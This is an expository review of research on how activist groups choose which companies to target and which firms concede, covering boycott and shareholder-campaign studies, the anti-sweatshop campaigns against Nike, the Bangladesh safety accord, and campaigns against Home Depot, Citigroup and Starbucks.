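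Lenox and Eesley also argued that activists should prefer firms short of cash, because a firm with plenty can pay lawyers and publicists to fight back. Other researchers expect the opposite, because a firm with plenty of cash can more easily afford what the activists want. Which is right probably depends on how much the demand would cost the firm. A firm short of cash may accept a cheap demand because it can't afford to fight, but it may be unable to meet an expensive one.

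Breitinger and Bonardi studied an earlier stage, when critics complain about a firm in the media or online but have not yet organised a campaign. They gathered 8,054 such criticisms of 451 multinationals between 2006 and 2009, excluding boycotts and other organised actions. All the firms came from a ranking that required over $10 billion in revenue. Even in this group, higher sales and a top consumer brand made criticism more likely. Mining companies also drew more criticism, while banks, insurers and travel companies drew less. Activists therefore seem to favour visible firms even before anyone makes a demand. But part of the effect may come from journalists, since a complaint about a famous company is more likely to be reported. The same bias affects every dataset built from newspapers.

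In shareholder campaigns, by contrast, firms with worse social performance received more resolutions, according to Breitinger and Bonardi's account of a study by Rehbein, Waddock and Graves. The study covered 1,944 resolutions on labour and the environment that shareholders put to 600 American firms in the 1990s. The result is what we would expect if shareholders targeted the worst performers first.

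The difference may come from the methods each kind of activist uses. Eesley, DeCelles and Lenox (2016), in *Through the Mud or in the Boardroom*, found that traditional activist groups rely on boycotts and protests, while religious groups and activist investors rely more on lawsuits and shareholder votes. Boycotts and protests were associated with more media attention, and lawsuits and shareholder votes were associated with investors seeing more risk in the firm. A group that works through the media needs a target the media will cover, while one that works through investors can pressure a laggard that most of the public has never heard of.

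### Reputation and claims of responsibility

King and McDonnell found that a responsible image attracts boycotts, and they give figures for the size of the effect in a related study, *Keeping Up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013). For an early manuscript of that study, they searched five national newspapers for boycotts of publicly traded companies in the United States between 1990 and 2005, and found 133 boycotts of 189 companies. They matched each target with three firms drawn at random from the 500 largest. To measure claims of responsibility, they counted the press releases each firm had issued about good works, such as disaster relief or environmental programmes, in the six months before the boycott.

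They then fitted a probit model, which estimates how much each trait changes a firm's probability of being a target. Probit coefficients are hard to interpret, so the last column below shows what each one means for a firm that would otherwise have had a 25 percent chance of being a target, roughly the share of firms in the sample that were boycotted.

| Difference between two otherwise similar firms | Probit coefficient | Chance of a boycott, instead of 25% |
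|---|---|---|
| Four press releases about good works instead of one | 0.581 (per unit of the square root) | 46% |
| One more boycott of the firm in the previous five years | 0.422 | 40% |
| One more boycott of its industry in the previous five years | 0.069 | 27% |
| Twice the assets | −0.102 (per unit of the logarithm) | 23% |

The researchers deliberately made boycotted firms a quarter of the sample, so a firm's real chance of being boycotted is far lower, but the comparison between traits still holds. Press releases on other subjects had no clear effect, so companies did not attract boycotts just by seeking publicity.

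The result for size seems to contradict the other studies. McDonnell and King suggest that large firms attract boycotts mainly because they publicise more good works. A simpler explanation is that their comparison firms all came from the 500 largest companies, so almost any group of boycotted firms would look small beside them.

The effect of press releases may also be smaller than it appears. Activists often contact a company privately before they call a boycott, so a company that expected one might have started publicising its good works early. The coming boycott would then have caused some of the press releases.

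King and McDonnell gave two explanations, that misconduct stands out against a good image and that a reputable target brings the cause publicity. Chemical Bank is an example of the first. In 1990, while the bank was publicising its part in a low-income housing programme, activists in Yonkers, New York, called for a boycott of it, claiming that its policies discriminated against low-income mortgage applicants.

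The two explanations are hard to separate because companies known for good works are often also famous. Breitinger and Bonardi's data help a little. Firms in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a list for investors of companies with good social and environmental records, received more criticism even after the researchers allowed for sales and brand. Few shoppers know which firms are in the index, so membership is unlikely to have added much to a firm's fame, and the result fits the first explanation better.

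McDonnell and King mention another reason, from earlier research, to target reputable firms, which is that other firms copy them. Activists who choose a target for this reason hope its concession will spread to other firms, much like activists who target the market leader first. These explanations could all hold even if reputable firms were no more likely to concede.

### Which firms conceded

About a quarter of the boycotts that received national media attention won concessions, according to *Consumer Boycotts* (2020), an article by the media analysis company Commetric. McDonnell and King report that in Brayden King's 2008 study of American boycotts from 1990 to 2005, companies were more likely to concede when the boycott received more press coverage and when their reputation had recently declined. Falling sales also made success more likely, according to civilresistance.info's summary of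 the study, *Brayden King*.

Firms whose reputation had recently improved were less likely to concede. McDonnell and King think this is because conceding implies that the activists were right, which a company that has just won public approval is reluctant to admit. A company that is losing approval may want to end the dispute quickly, and may have less money or will to defend itself.

Boycotters chose firms with a good reputation, while the firms that gave way tended to have a worsening one. A respected company whose reputation has just begun to decline can fit both descriptions. But activists who treat a good reputation as a sign of responsiveness are likely to overestimate their chances against a company whose reputation is still rising.

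A firm's response also depends on the campaign itself. In 2006, Eesley and Lenox studied how firms responded to over 600 actions by activists and other outside groups between 1971 and 2003. On the same question, Boston College's *What drives firm response to stakeholders?* reports that firms responded more to groups with greater financial assets and to demands that the public seems to consider legitimate. They were also more likely to agree when a group targeted several companies at once.

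That last result counts against pressing firms one at a time. A firm that expects its rivals to face the same demand has less reason to fear losing business to them if it agrees. But groups may press many companies at once mainly when the demand is easy to meet, which would explain the concessions. A group with a small budget would also have to spread it across all the firms, and poorer groups already did worse.

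*NGO Activism* (Fioretti, Saint-Jean and Smith, 2024, revised 2026) uses a larger and more recent dataset of about 2,500 campaigns by international organisations against American firms. It focuses on the firm's annual general meeting, when shareholders vote on proposals and press coverage peaks. Campaigns were five to six times more likely in the week of the meeting than at other times. Campaigns that week brought the organisation publicity and, if it was young, more donations, but had little effect on that year's votes because most shareholders had already voted by proxy. Campaigns in the months before the meeting increased support for environmental and social proposals, and the firms' ratings on these subjects later improved.

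The effect also depended on ownership, with campaigns working best where it was neither very concentrated nor very dispersed. Fioretti and colleagues explain that a few large owners can act without an activist's help, while thousands of small ones each leave the effort to somebody else. When ownership is between these extremes, a campaign gives shareholders a cause to unite behind. Two firms with the same conduct and reputation can therefore respond differently because of who holds their shares.

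In Baron's 2009 model, weak groups target the firm that gives in more easily and highly capable groups target the more resistant one. If groups followed this pattern as they grew, their targets should have changed with experience. Fioretti and colleagues found no systematic change in the observable traits of targeted firms, although experienced organisations campaigned earlier in the year. Some groups may still have moved on to harder targets, since responsiveness is only partly visible in such data.

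### Concessions and image repair

A company can respond to a boycott without doing what the boycotters want. In McDonnell and King's manuscript, boycotted companies issued an average of 3.30 press releases about good works in the six months before the boycott was announced and 4.31 in the six months after. The average for comparison firms rose by only 0.17. The published study covers 221 boycotted firms and found a smaller increase in positive statements, of up to 12 percent, according to Georgetown University's *Boycotts Convince Highly Reputable Companies to Increase Giving*. Highly reputable firms increased their charitable activity by up to 30 percent.

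The effect of reputation depended on how much a firm had publicised its good works before the boycott. McDonnell and King scored each firm's reputation from 0 to 3, using *Fortune* magazine's ranking of admired companies. Their estimates imply that a better reputation went with a larger increase in press releases on good works among firms that had issued more than about three before the boycott, and with a smaller increase among firms that had issued fewer. At nine earlier releases, each step up the reputation scale added about 1.2 to the increase, while at one it subtracted about 0.7. A company admired for its good works publicised more of them when activists attacked it, whereas a company admired for other reasons could rely on its existing reputation.

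This looks much more like image repair than concession. Companies that conceded to a boycott increased their press releases no more than those that refused, and the correlation between conceding and issuing more releases was below 0.01. Mary-Hunter McDonnell told Georgetown that the charitable activity did not necessarily address the issue activists were protesting. Each announcement was about as long as before and no more likely to involve a donation. The announcements did seem to protect companies, since those that issued more were less likely to fall in *Fortune*'s ranking over the next two years.

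McDonnell thought activists would still see the extra giving as a good thing. Charities may well benefit, but a campaigner who wants a particular practice to stop should not count a donation to the arts as a partial victory. There is also no sign in the data that companies gave to charity instead of conceding. If they had, the firms that refused would have increased their announcements more than the firms that conceded.

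Protests can also change what a company tells the public more than what it does. *Organizational Responses to Public and Private Politics* (Hiatt, Grandy and Lee, 2015) studied American oil and gas companies from 1982 to 2010. The companies responded to protests by changing how they presented themselves to outsiders, but they changed their internal practices when activists testified in Congress, which can impose new rules on a company whatever its public image.

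Pressure from investors has produced more substantial changes. *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* (Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma, 2026) found that firms targeted by environmentally minded investors reduced their emissions, and ruled out lower production and plant closures as the explanation. It also found that firms responded to the investors' specific demands, which is better evidence of concession than a general increase in good works. But investors have votes and can replace directors, so an outside group that can only threaten a boycott should not expect the same result.

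### How firms adapt to campaigns

A firm that refuses at first may give way later, as Nike did. Under the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, outsiders can see how receptive a company is to shareholders' proposals. Until 2009 the SEC let companies keep proposals about environmental risk off the ballot. Mead Corporation did so in 2001, whereas Gillette conceded to such a proposal in 2003, so the shareholders withdrew it before the meeting.

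McDonnell and colleagues suggest that the committees and reports a company adopts to defend itself later make it more receptive, because they give independent directors and outsiders the information and authority to hold it to its promises. A new committee may therefore matter more than an increase in press releases, because it remains after the boycott ends. But shareholder proposals are formal and often modest requests, and a firm that is receptive to them may still resist a boycott whose demands would cost it a great deal.

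Eesley and colleagues found that earlier concessions made a firm more open to further protests and boycotts but protected it from hostile shareholder votes, according to strategy+business' *Sorting through Corporate Protest Tactics*. The Starbucks managers who feared looking like an easy target were therefore right to worry about confrontational groups, but had less reason to worry about investors.

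Other companies in the industry react too. To explain why, Amer and Bonardi draw on research on environmental inspections, in which factory managers judge their own risk by how often inspectors visit other plants. Activists do sometimes move from firm to firm. Viva!, a British animal rights group that campaigned over duck farming, demonstrated against Marks & Spencer in 2004 and turned to Sainsbury's in 2009. But in Amer and Bonardi's study, only mid-range firms improved after an attack on a competitor, so pressing one firm is unlikely to do much to change the worst performers.

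### The selection problem

Activists pick their targets partly because they expect to win, so their success rate does not show how they would do against other firms. Even if a quarter of nationally reported boycotts succeed, a boycott of a randomly chosen company may be much less likely to succeed.

Suppose an industry has 100 firms. Forty are soft and would concede to a campaign 60 percent of the time, and the other 60 are hard and would concede 10 percent of the time. Activists can recognise soft firms fairly well, so 16 of the 20 firms they target are soft. They can expect 10 concessions, a success rate of 50 percent. Only 24 of the remaining 80 firms are soft, so the same campaign against all 80 would produce 20 concessions, or 25 percent. Anyone who assumed the activists' 50 percent success rate would hold for those firms would expect 40 concessions, twice as many as the campaign would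 produce.

Selection can also make firms look less responsive than they are. Many groups write to companies privately first, and a company that agrees then never appears in newspaper reports of boycotts. If 30 of the 40 soft firms agreed by letter, the group would have only 10 soft firms left to press in public. If it targeted those 10 and 10 hard firms, with the same chances of conceding as before, it could expect 7 victories in 20 public campaigns, or 35 percent. A researcher working from newspapers would miss the 30 firms that had already agreed.

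Nobody knows how common such private agreements are. Breitinger and Bonardi cite a study by Wright and Boudet, which found that campaigns began in only about half of the places where one might expect activists to organise. In the other half, some firms may have settled privately, and elsewhere people may not have organised at all. Leaving out these cases could therefore bias the success rate in either direction.

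Comparing targets with firms that activists left alone can still misjudge a campaign's effect. The comparison understates the effect if competitors also improve because they fear being next, as some British firms in Amer and Bonardi's study did, and overstates it if activists chose firms that were about to change anyway.

To correct for how targets are selected, McDonnell and King first estimated how likely each firm was to face a boycott, then accounted for this when analysing how boycotted firms responded. The correction was statistically significant in two of their four models, so selection seemed to affect the results. The method requires at least one trait that affects the chance of being targeted but has no direct effect on the response. They used past boycotts of the firm and its industry, which they found were uncorrelated with the later change in press releases. The same assumption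 would be doubtful in a study of concessions, since repeated boycotts can eventually make a company more receptive.

*Friend or Foe*, a study of climate innovation at 500 large American firms over 25 years, instead matched firms that environmental groups had confronted or worked with to similar firms that had experienced neither. Confrontation led to more innovation overall, while cooperation led to less but was better at producing novel ideas. Matching can account only for traits researchers can measure, and activists may know things about a company that no database records, such as which executives privately agree with them.

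Fioretti and colleagues also studied pressure from the Fashion Transparency Index, which grades clothing brands on how much they disclose. The index comes out each year around the anniversary of the Rana Plaza disaster, the 2013 collapse of a garment factory building in Bangladesh, so the calendar determines when the pressure comes. Because firms hold their annual meetings on different dates, the index comes out well before the shareholder vote at some firms and too late to affect it at others. The effects were similar in direction and size to those in the full dataset. This is good evidence that early pressure works better than late pressure, at least on clothing brands. It cannot show whether a famous brand is more likely to give way than an obscure supplier, because the index fixes in advance which firms come under pressure.

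In Baron, Neale and Rao's laboratory experiment, an online game about internet privacy, participants playing the companies offered the cooperative group more when the confrontational group threatened more harm, as the model predicts. Participants acting as donors also moved money from the cooperative group to the confrontational one, and moved more when the groups cared about their combined achievements. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* presents the experiment as a way to measure such behaviour, not as a test of the theory. The rules required the company that came under attack to give in, so the experiment could not show which kind of company would have refused.

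## The anti-sweatshop movement and the targeting of Nike

In the 1990s, activists could credibly have accused nearly any large American clothing company of benefiting from sweatshops, the sociologist Tim Bartley said in Ohio State University's *Study Finds Why Some Firms are “Named and Shamed” by Activists* (2014). Activists focused on a few companies, including Nike, Gap, Walmart and the shirtmaker Phillips-Van Heusen.

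Nike owed much of its notoriety to one campaigner, Jeff Ballinger, who studied workers at its Indonesian suppliers with grants from USAID. According to *Improving the Conditions of Workers?* (Harrison and Scorse, 2005), *Harper's* published a short article by Ballinger in 1992, CBS featured him in a 1993 report on Nike's workers, and by 1994 *The New York Times*, *The Economist* and *Rolling Stone* were criticising the company. In 1998 Nike's chief executive, Phil Knight, admitted that its product had "become synonymous with slave wages, forced overtime and arbitrary abuse".

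Walmart's worst publicity came from a clothing line it sold under the name of Kathie Lee Gifford, a television presenter. According to the labels, part of the profits would go to children's causes. In 1996 the National Labor Committee, a small campaign group led by Charles Kernaghan, brought a 15-year-old Honduran orphan named Wendy Diaz to the United States. She had worked since the age of 13 at a factory that made the clothes. Kernaghan said that such companies "live or die by their image". Anti-sweatshop activists seldom called for boycotts, because lost orders would have hurt the workers, so they relied more than most campaigners do on embarrassing companies.

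Activists did not target companies without much of an image. In Aguascalientes, Mexico, one factory sewed shirts for the sportswear maker Tultex, and another nearby made jeans for Liz Claiborne. Wages and hours at the two were similar, but activists scrutinised Liz Claiborne over its suppliers in the region and left Tultex alone. Tultex had spent little on giving its brands any special meaning, and few people in business admired it.

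### What the targets had in common

Bartley and Curtis Child, also a sociologist, tested whether this pattern held across the industry. They followed 151 large American clothing, textile and footwear firms from 1993 to 2000, including the many that activists ignored. They identified targets from 1,467 articles on labour issues in two trade journals, *Bobbin* and *Women's Wear Daily*. A firm counted as a target in any year in which an outside group tried to change its labour practices, whether by protesting at shops, handing out leaflets or suing. They excluded ordinary American contract disputes that involved only unions.

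The trade journals avoid much of the bias of datasets built from newspapers. When Bartley and Child checked nine newspapers, they found only a quarter of the 1994 targets they had identified and half of the 1996 targets. Over the whole period, activists targeted 40 of the 151 firms (26.5 percent), and they targeted 60 percent of those 40 in more than one year.

Bartley and Child measured size by total assets. They considered a firm's brand prominent if *Advertising Age* had listed the firm among the biggest advertisers or the year's marketing successes, and its reputation good if executives and analysts rated it above its industry's average in *Fortune*'s survey. The table shows the effect of each trait with the others held constant.

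| Trait | Effect on the odds of being a target in a given year |
|---|---|
| More assets | Higher |
| Prominent brand | More than doubled |
| Good reputation in business | Multiplied by almost 2.5 |
| Already a target in an earlier year | Higher |
| Charitable foundation, or a place in an index of responsible companies | No clear effect |
| Early reliance on foreign factories | No clear effect for most firms |

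Odds differ from probabilities. A firm with a 10 percent chance of becoming a target has odds of 1 to 9. Doubling those odds raises its chance to 18 percent, and multiplying them by 2.5 raises it to 22 percent. A firm with both a prominent brand and a good reputation would have about a 36 percent chance.

Nike was a branded marketer, a firm that designs and advertises goods but owns no factories. Such firms' odds of being targeted were almost 20 times those of general retailers of the same size. The gap narrowed but did not disappear once Bartley and Child controlled for brand and reputation. Bartley told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that branded marketers may also have put more pressure on their suppliers than other firms did, in which case activists were partly responding to worse conduct.

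Bartley and Child scored combinations of traits from 0 to 1 by how reliably each went with being a major target. Large firms with a prominent brand, a good reputation, a foundation and a place in the responsibility index scored 0.93. Small firms with no prominent brand, good reputation or foundation very rarely became major targets, though some bought from the same countries. A few large firms were not major targets either, including some that had a foundation but no prominent brand, good reputation or place in the index.

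Links to good causes therefore added to a firm's risk only when the firm was already conspicuous. In the boycott data, by contrast, firms that publicised good works were more likely to be targeted. The difference may be because few clothing firms in the 1990s had emphasised their social responsibility. Individual activists did look for hypocrisy, and Phillips-Van Heusen attracted extra attention because its chief executive sat on the board of Human Rights Watch.

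### Easy to shame or easy to beat

If the activists had targeted market leaders first, they would have favoured large firms, which they did. But they would have had little reason to care about advertising, and would have pressed the five biggest general retailers especially hard, because those retailers had enormous influence over factories. Bartley and Child found that the five were no more likely to be targeted than their size alone would predict.

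The results fit better with a separate rule of picking the firm that is easiest to shame. That rule overlaps with the responsive-first rule, because a company that has spent heavily on its image has more to lose by refusing. But activists also get publicity from naming a famous company, even one they expect to refuse. Bartley and Child recorded which firms activists pressed, not which ones conceded, and their data cannot separate the pursuit of concessions from the pursuit of publicity.

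Individual campaigns suggest that the two kinds of firm were often different. After the success against Gifford, Kernaghan turned to Disney, whose wholesome image made it look like an ideal target. Disney sent people to inspect its contractors in Haiti but publicly denied or ignored the charges, and shoppers did not respond. One contractor pulled out of Haiti and its plant closed. Parents may have found it hard to refuse a child who wanted a Disney toy, and Disney's chief executive, Michael Eisner, had no well-known ties to human rights causes that would have made him look hypocritical. Nike, too, at first denied any responsibility for its suppliers' factories, and it took years to give way even though it was very easy to embarrass.

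These data don't measure conditions in each firm's factories, so nobody can use them to test properly whether activists targeted the worst firms first. Tultex is a reason to doubt that they did. Brayden King told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that "sometimes the worst companies are ignored" if they have invested little in their brand or reputation.

### What the campaigns cost the firms

Bartley and Child examined the damage in an earlier paper, *Movements, Markets, and Fields* (2011). They used regressions that compare each firm with itself across years, and event studies, which look for unusual share price movements around the date of a protest or exposé. Economic Sociology & Political Economy's *How does “naming and shaming” by Social Movements influence corporations?* summarises the results. Sales fell only at certain types of firm, and share prices reacted. Good reputations suffered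 modestly, but firms' rankings against one another changed little. Campaigns also affected specialised ratings of corporate responsibility.

According to Ohio State University, the firms that lost sales were specialised clothing and footwear brands, and major campaign events depressed share prices at least for a while. Specialised brands were more exposed than general retailers because someone put off Nike's shoes has little else to buy from Nike, while someone put off Walmart's shirts may still buy groceries there. Activists could therefore threaten a specialised brand with more harm for the same effort.

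Activists may have kept returning to the same firms partly because earlier campaigns had done only modest damage to the firms' reputations, so the firms still had good reputations to lose.

Consumers' attitudes also made threats more useful than rewards. In a small American survey in 1999, nearly two thirds of respondents said they would not buy a T-shirt made under poor conditions at any price. Yet respondents would pay on average only 87 cents extra for a $10 shirt that they knew came from a good factory. A company could thus lose a great deal by being exposed, but it had little to gain by improving its factories first and advertising the fact. (People may of course behave less scrupulously in a shop than in a survey.)

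AlterNet's *Bringing Down Niketown* (2000) reported that other companies saw what happened to Nike and did not want to be the next target. Reebok, Nike's rival, created an award for human rights activists. Critics called this hypocritical but pressed Reebok less aggressively.

### Wages and jobs in Indonesia

The best evidence on workers comes from the economists Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse, who used the Indonesian government's compulsory survey of manufacturers to follow wages from 1990 to 1996. They compared the industries activists were campaigning about with the rest of manufacturing. The figures below are average yearly wages for unskilled workers, in 1996 dollars.

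| Type of plant | 1990 | 1996 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporters of textiles, clothing and shoes | $623 | $886 | +$263 |
| Exporters in other industries | $824 | $905 | +$81 |
| Domestic textile, clothing and shoe plants | $459 | $613 | +$154 |
| Domestic plants in other industries | $483 | $661 | +$178 |

Exporters of clothing and shoes raised wages by $182 more than other exporters, nearly closing a gap of $201. Domestic plants in the same industries, which did not sell to Nike's customers, raised wages by $24 less than domestic plants in other industries.

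These averages could reflect other causes. Indonesia more than doubled its real minimum wage in the same period, partly because the United States was threatening to withdraw trade privileges. *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (Harrison and Scorse 2004) estimates how much of the wage increase came from the higher minimum. It finds that plants raised pay by about half a percent for each 1 percent by which the new minimum exceeded their old wage. The average gap was 50 percent, so the law accounts for a real wage increase of about 25 percent.

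They then looked at the districts where activists had concentrated on suppliers to Nike, Reebok and Adidas. Between 1990 and 1996 real wages at foreign-owned and exporting clothing and shoe plants there rose 20 to 25 percent more than at similar plants in other districts. Skilled workers at the same plants got no such increase. If the plants had simply been doing well, they would probably have paid their skilled workers more too, so this is good evidence that the campaigns raised pay.

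Economists had warned that higher wages would reduce employment. The minimum wage did reduce unskilled employment, by as much as 10 percentage points, but Harrison and Scorse found no such loss from the campaigns. The average exporter of textiles, clothing or shoes grew from 404 production workers in 1990 to 766 in 1996. The published version of the study, *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse 2010), reports lower profits, less investment and a greater risk of closure at smaller plants, but still no significant effect on employment.

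Nike could afford the wage increase. In 1998 it estimated that labour in its overseas factories made up about 4 percent of the cost of a $90 pair of shoes, or $3.60, so doubling wages would have added another $3.60. Harrison and Scorse warn that campaigns may achieve less in industries with thin margins and no famous brands. They also note that Nike had begun moving production to China, Vietnam and Cambodia, so some of the gains may have been temporary. Displacement could therefore occur within a single company, as it moved orders between countries.

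### Firms the activists left alone

Indonesia's domestic clothing plants did not raise wages faster than other domestic plants, as they should have if shaming Nike had improved the whole industry. Harrison and Scorse's figures provide less evidence about foreign brands that escaped attention.

Many clothing companies adopted codes of conduct, but fewer accepted outside inspection. Levi Strauss adopted a code in 1992, after an American government investigation of its suppliers on the Pacific island of Saipan, and by 2000 most of the big, visible clothing retailers had done the same. The Fair Labor Association, set up to check compliance with a shared code, grew out of talks that President Clinton convened in 1996, and by late 2000 it had only 12 corporate members. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Redefining social responsibility*, its founders included Nike, Levi Strauss, Liz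 Claiborne and Phillips-Van Heusen, all of which activists had already pressured. Even these companies' suppliers still had much to improve. Inspectors found that a Philippine factory making Levi's jeans docked 30 percent of a seamstress's wages if she arrived 31 minutes late.

Activists evidently thought that the less famous brands had not caught up. Before the 2004 Olympics, the Clean Clothes Campaign, a European labour rights network, published a report on Puma, Asics, Umbro and five other sportswear brands that it ranked just below Nike, Reebok and Adidas.

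Years of pressure seem to have made Nike quicker to respond. In 2001, after student protests, American universities pressed Nike and Reebok over dismissals at Kukdong, a Mexican factory that made college sweatshirts. The American Prospect reported that the two companies got the factory to take back hundreds of workers, including union organisers. Ten years later an Indonesian factory called PT Kizone closed, leaving 2,700 people without jobs or legally required severance pay. Nike agreed at once to pay its share, according to Solidarity's *The Rise (and Fall?) of Adidas*, an activist's account. Adidas, which had avoided much of the earlier scrutiny, refused at first. Two companies are too few to prove this, but their responses suggest that the campaigns changed Nike more than they changed its competitors.

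### The Bangladesh safety accord

A later campaign won over a willing company before it won over the largest buyers. In March 2012 PVH (formerly Phillips-Van Heusen) signed an agreement with unions and labour groups on fire and building safety in Bangladesh. PVH was under pressure to sign because ABC News was preparing a report on a fire that had killed 29 people at a factory making clothes for Tommy Hilfiger, one of its brands. The agreement provided for independent inspections with published results and obliged companies to ensure that their suppliers could pay for repairs.

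The agreement would take effect only when four companies had signed. This meant the first signatory would not carry the cost alone, and it was practical because several brands often share a factory. Tchibo, a German retailer, signed in September 2012. Gap took part in the talks but then announced its own programme. In November a fire at the Tazreen factory, which had made clothes for Walmart, killed more than 110 workers, but still no third company joined. More than a year after PVH signed, the agreement had not come into force.

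On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people. On 13 May H&M, the largest buyer of clothes from Bangladesh, agreed to sign what became the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Inditex, which owns Zara, and other big European retailers joined within days, and more than 200 companies eventually signed. Walmart and Gap did not sign, and helped set up a rival scheme that gave unions less power.

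PVH was a small buyer in Bangladesh compared with H&M, though its worldwide sales were nearly $6 billion. Its concession alone changed no factories. The disaster made the leaders more willing to sign, and there is little sign that PVH's concession did. But the unions already had a finished text from their agreements with PVH and Tchibo, so H&M could sign less than three weeks after the collapse, while the public was still paying attention. If the unions had waited for H&M, they would have had to begin negotiating after the disaster, and the pressure might have faded before they agreed on terms.

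## Timber, banking and coffee: campaigns that began with the market leader

In Bangladesh, a willing company signed an agreement, but it changed nothing until the largest buyer joined. Other campaigners have started with the largest firm. In *WatchRAN*, a retrospective on its first 30 years, the Rainforest Action Network (RAN) wrote "We target the biggest players" and gave Home Depot and Citicorp as examples. Global Exchange likewise chose Starbucks in coffee. All three companies conceded, and some of their competitors followed. But two of the three had conceded to activists before, so their size was not the only reason to expect a win.

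### Home Depot and old-growth wood

RAN turned to retailers because its earlier victories had moved logging elsewhere instead of reducing it. In 1995 it campaigned to save the Headwaters redwood forest in California, and red cedar from British Columbia became the main substitute for redwood. The logging company MacMillan Bloedel then agreed to spare the province's Clayoquot Sound, but moved further north to log the Great Bear Rainforest. By 1997, according to *Felling the Lumbering Giants* (Krill, 2001), campaigners had concluded that they needed to protect all old-growth forests at once. Wood from the Amazon and the Great Bear was sold in the same home improvement stores, so they targeted those stores.

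Home Depot was the largest of these chains, with about 10 percent of the American lumber market. The campaigners hoped that others would copy it, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Rainforest Action Network gets Home Depot to stop buying old growth wood*. Rainforest Action Network (RAN) also complained in *Fueling the chain saws* that the company was stalling on an earlier promise to stop selling old-growth wood. Home Depot had already dropped old-growth redwood in 1997 after RAN members sent it thousands of letters, as the group reported in *The Home Depot Decides Not to Sell Old-Growth Redwood*. RAN's stated reason for choosing Home Depot was mostly its size, but RAN also had good evidence that the company would respond.

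The national campaign opened in October 1998 with protests at 75 Home Depot stores. An employee phoned RAN with the loudspeaker code, which was the same at every store. Benac (2026) recounts in *Rainforest Radicals* that protesters in Philadelphia used it to invite shoppers to aisle seven to see how mahogany doors were destroying the Amazon, and that the manager ran to the aisle and found nobody there. Activists also spoke against new stores at council and zoning meetings.

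In May 1999 a Home Depot shareholder resolution to phase out old-growth wood won 11 percent support, according to Trillium Asset Management, an investment firm that had helped file it. Home Depot said it did not want "arbitrary deadlines" because it might lose business to competitors that still sold the wood. But on 26 August it committed to stop selling wood from endangered forests by the end of 2002 and to give preference to certified wood.

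### Citigroup and project lending

RAN wrote to Citigroup in April 2000, asking it to stop financing projects that extracted fossil fuels or destroyed forests. Michael Brune later told CFO, a magazine for finance executives, that RAN started with Citigroup because it was the largest lender to industries such as logging, mining, oil and gas. According to *Anatomy of a Corporate Campaign Rainforest Action Network and Citigroup (A)* (Baron and Yurday, 2004), RAN wanted to change Citigroup and eventually all lenders. Another reason for choosing the bank was that it depended on its public image. Brune did not mention any sign that Citigroup was willing to change, and he recalled that in the 1990s banks would not return his group's calls.

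Citigroup agreed to meet RAN and kept meeting for two years without negotiating anything. Brune thought it was stalling. Meanwhile RAN asked customers to cut up their Citi cards, and by its own count about 20,000 did. It also organised students at more than 60 colleges and bought a full-page newspaper advertisement that portrayed the chairman, Sandy Weill, as an environmental villain. Weill saw it while on holiday in Europe with his family.

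Ilyse Hogue, who managed the campaign, said in Baron and Yurday's *Anatomy of a Corporate Campaign Rainforest Action Network and Citigroup (C)* (2004) that it gained traction only in the summer of 2002. By then Citigroup was being criticized for helping to finance Enron and for tainted research at its brokerage. The timing fits Brayden King's finding that companies concede more often when their reputation has recently declined. In April 2003 RAN ran television advertisements in which film stars cut up their cards, and about a week later the two sides declared a ceasefire. Citigroup published its new policy in January 2004. It promised not to finance projects that degrade "critical natural habitats", set rules for investment in rainforests, and committed to reporting the emissions of the power projects it financed.

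Fortune's *The Mosquito In The Tent* (2004) called Citigroup "a friendly target" compared with the paper and timber company Boise Cascade, but that was after the bank had given in. RAN could not have known in 2000 that a scandal would weaken Citigroup two years later, and it had to campaign for almost four years to get the policy.

### Starbucks and fair trade coffee

In November 1999 Global Exchange asked Starbucks to offer coffee with the Fair Trade label in all its stores. The label guarantees farmers a minimum price. Starbucks then controlled 20 percent of the American specialty coffee industry, according to Bohemian's *Fair-Trade Coffee*, and had about 2,300 stores. The company replied that it couldn't sell the coffee until customers wanted it.

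In Gallander's *Interview with Deborah James, Fair Trade Director at Global Exchange* (2002), James, who led the Starbucks campaign, gave the company's claims of social responsibility as one of her reasons for choosing it. She also knew that an earlier campaign had pushed Starbucks into adopting a code of conduct in the mid-1990s, and that the group behind that campaign was disillusioned with how little the company had done to implement the code. This history made Starbucks look willing to make commitments, though not necessarily to act on them.

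James found much the same in person. Starbucks was happy to talk, but she believed it held meetings to avoid granting activists' demands. In early 2000 a television station showed children as young as eight working in Guatemalan fields that sold coffee to Starbucks. The next day Global Exchange demonstrated at a San Francisco branch and announced a protest at the shareholders' meeting, and the company then arranged to meet the group. Starbucks bought 75,000 pounds of Fair Trade coffee, which James considered far too little for a company of its size. Global Exchange planned about 30 demonstrations for 13 April. On 10 April Starbucks agreed to sell Fair Trade coffee across the country, and the demonstrators held victory celebrations instead.

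Because of its responsible image, Starbucks met with the activists quickly, but it conceded only when protests were three days away. Its friendliness was a poor guide to how readily it would concede.

### Size and willingness in the same firm

Home Depot and Starbucks led their markets, had brands to protect and had yielded to activists before, so their concessions equally support starting with the market leader and starting with the most responsive firm.

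More victories against large, willing firms would not show whether size or willingness explains the success. If activists press ten such firms and win eight times, it may be that large firms give in eight times out of ten whatever their attitude, or that willing firms give in at that rate and unwilling ones never do. Only campaigns against large, unwilling firms and small, willing ones could distinguish between these explanations.

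Such campaigns are scarce partly because size can make a consumer business easier to pressure. Activists could picket every Home Depot store, and every planned store needed permission from local officials whom they could lobby. A retailer with one store offers far fewer opportunities. A company's willingness to change is also hard to establish afterwards, because companies rarely admit that pressure worked. Ron Jarvis, who oversaw Home Depot's wood purchasing, told Fortune, "RAN didn't change our path", although he conceded that the group had brought the issue to senior managers very quickly. If he was right, RAN chose a firm that was already changing, but a company that fears further campaigns would say the same thing whether or not it was true.

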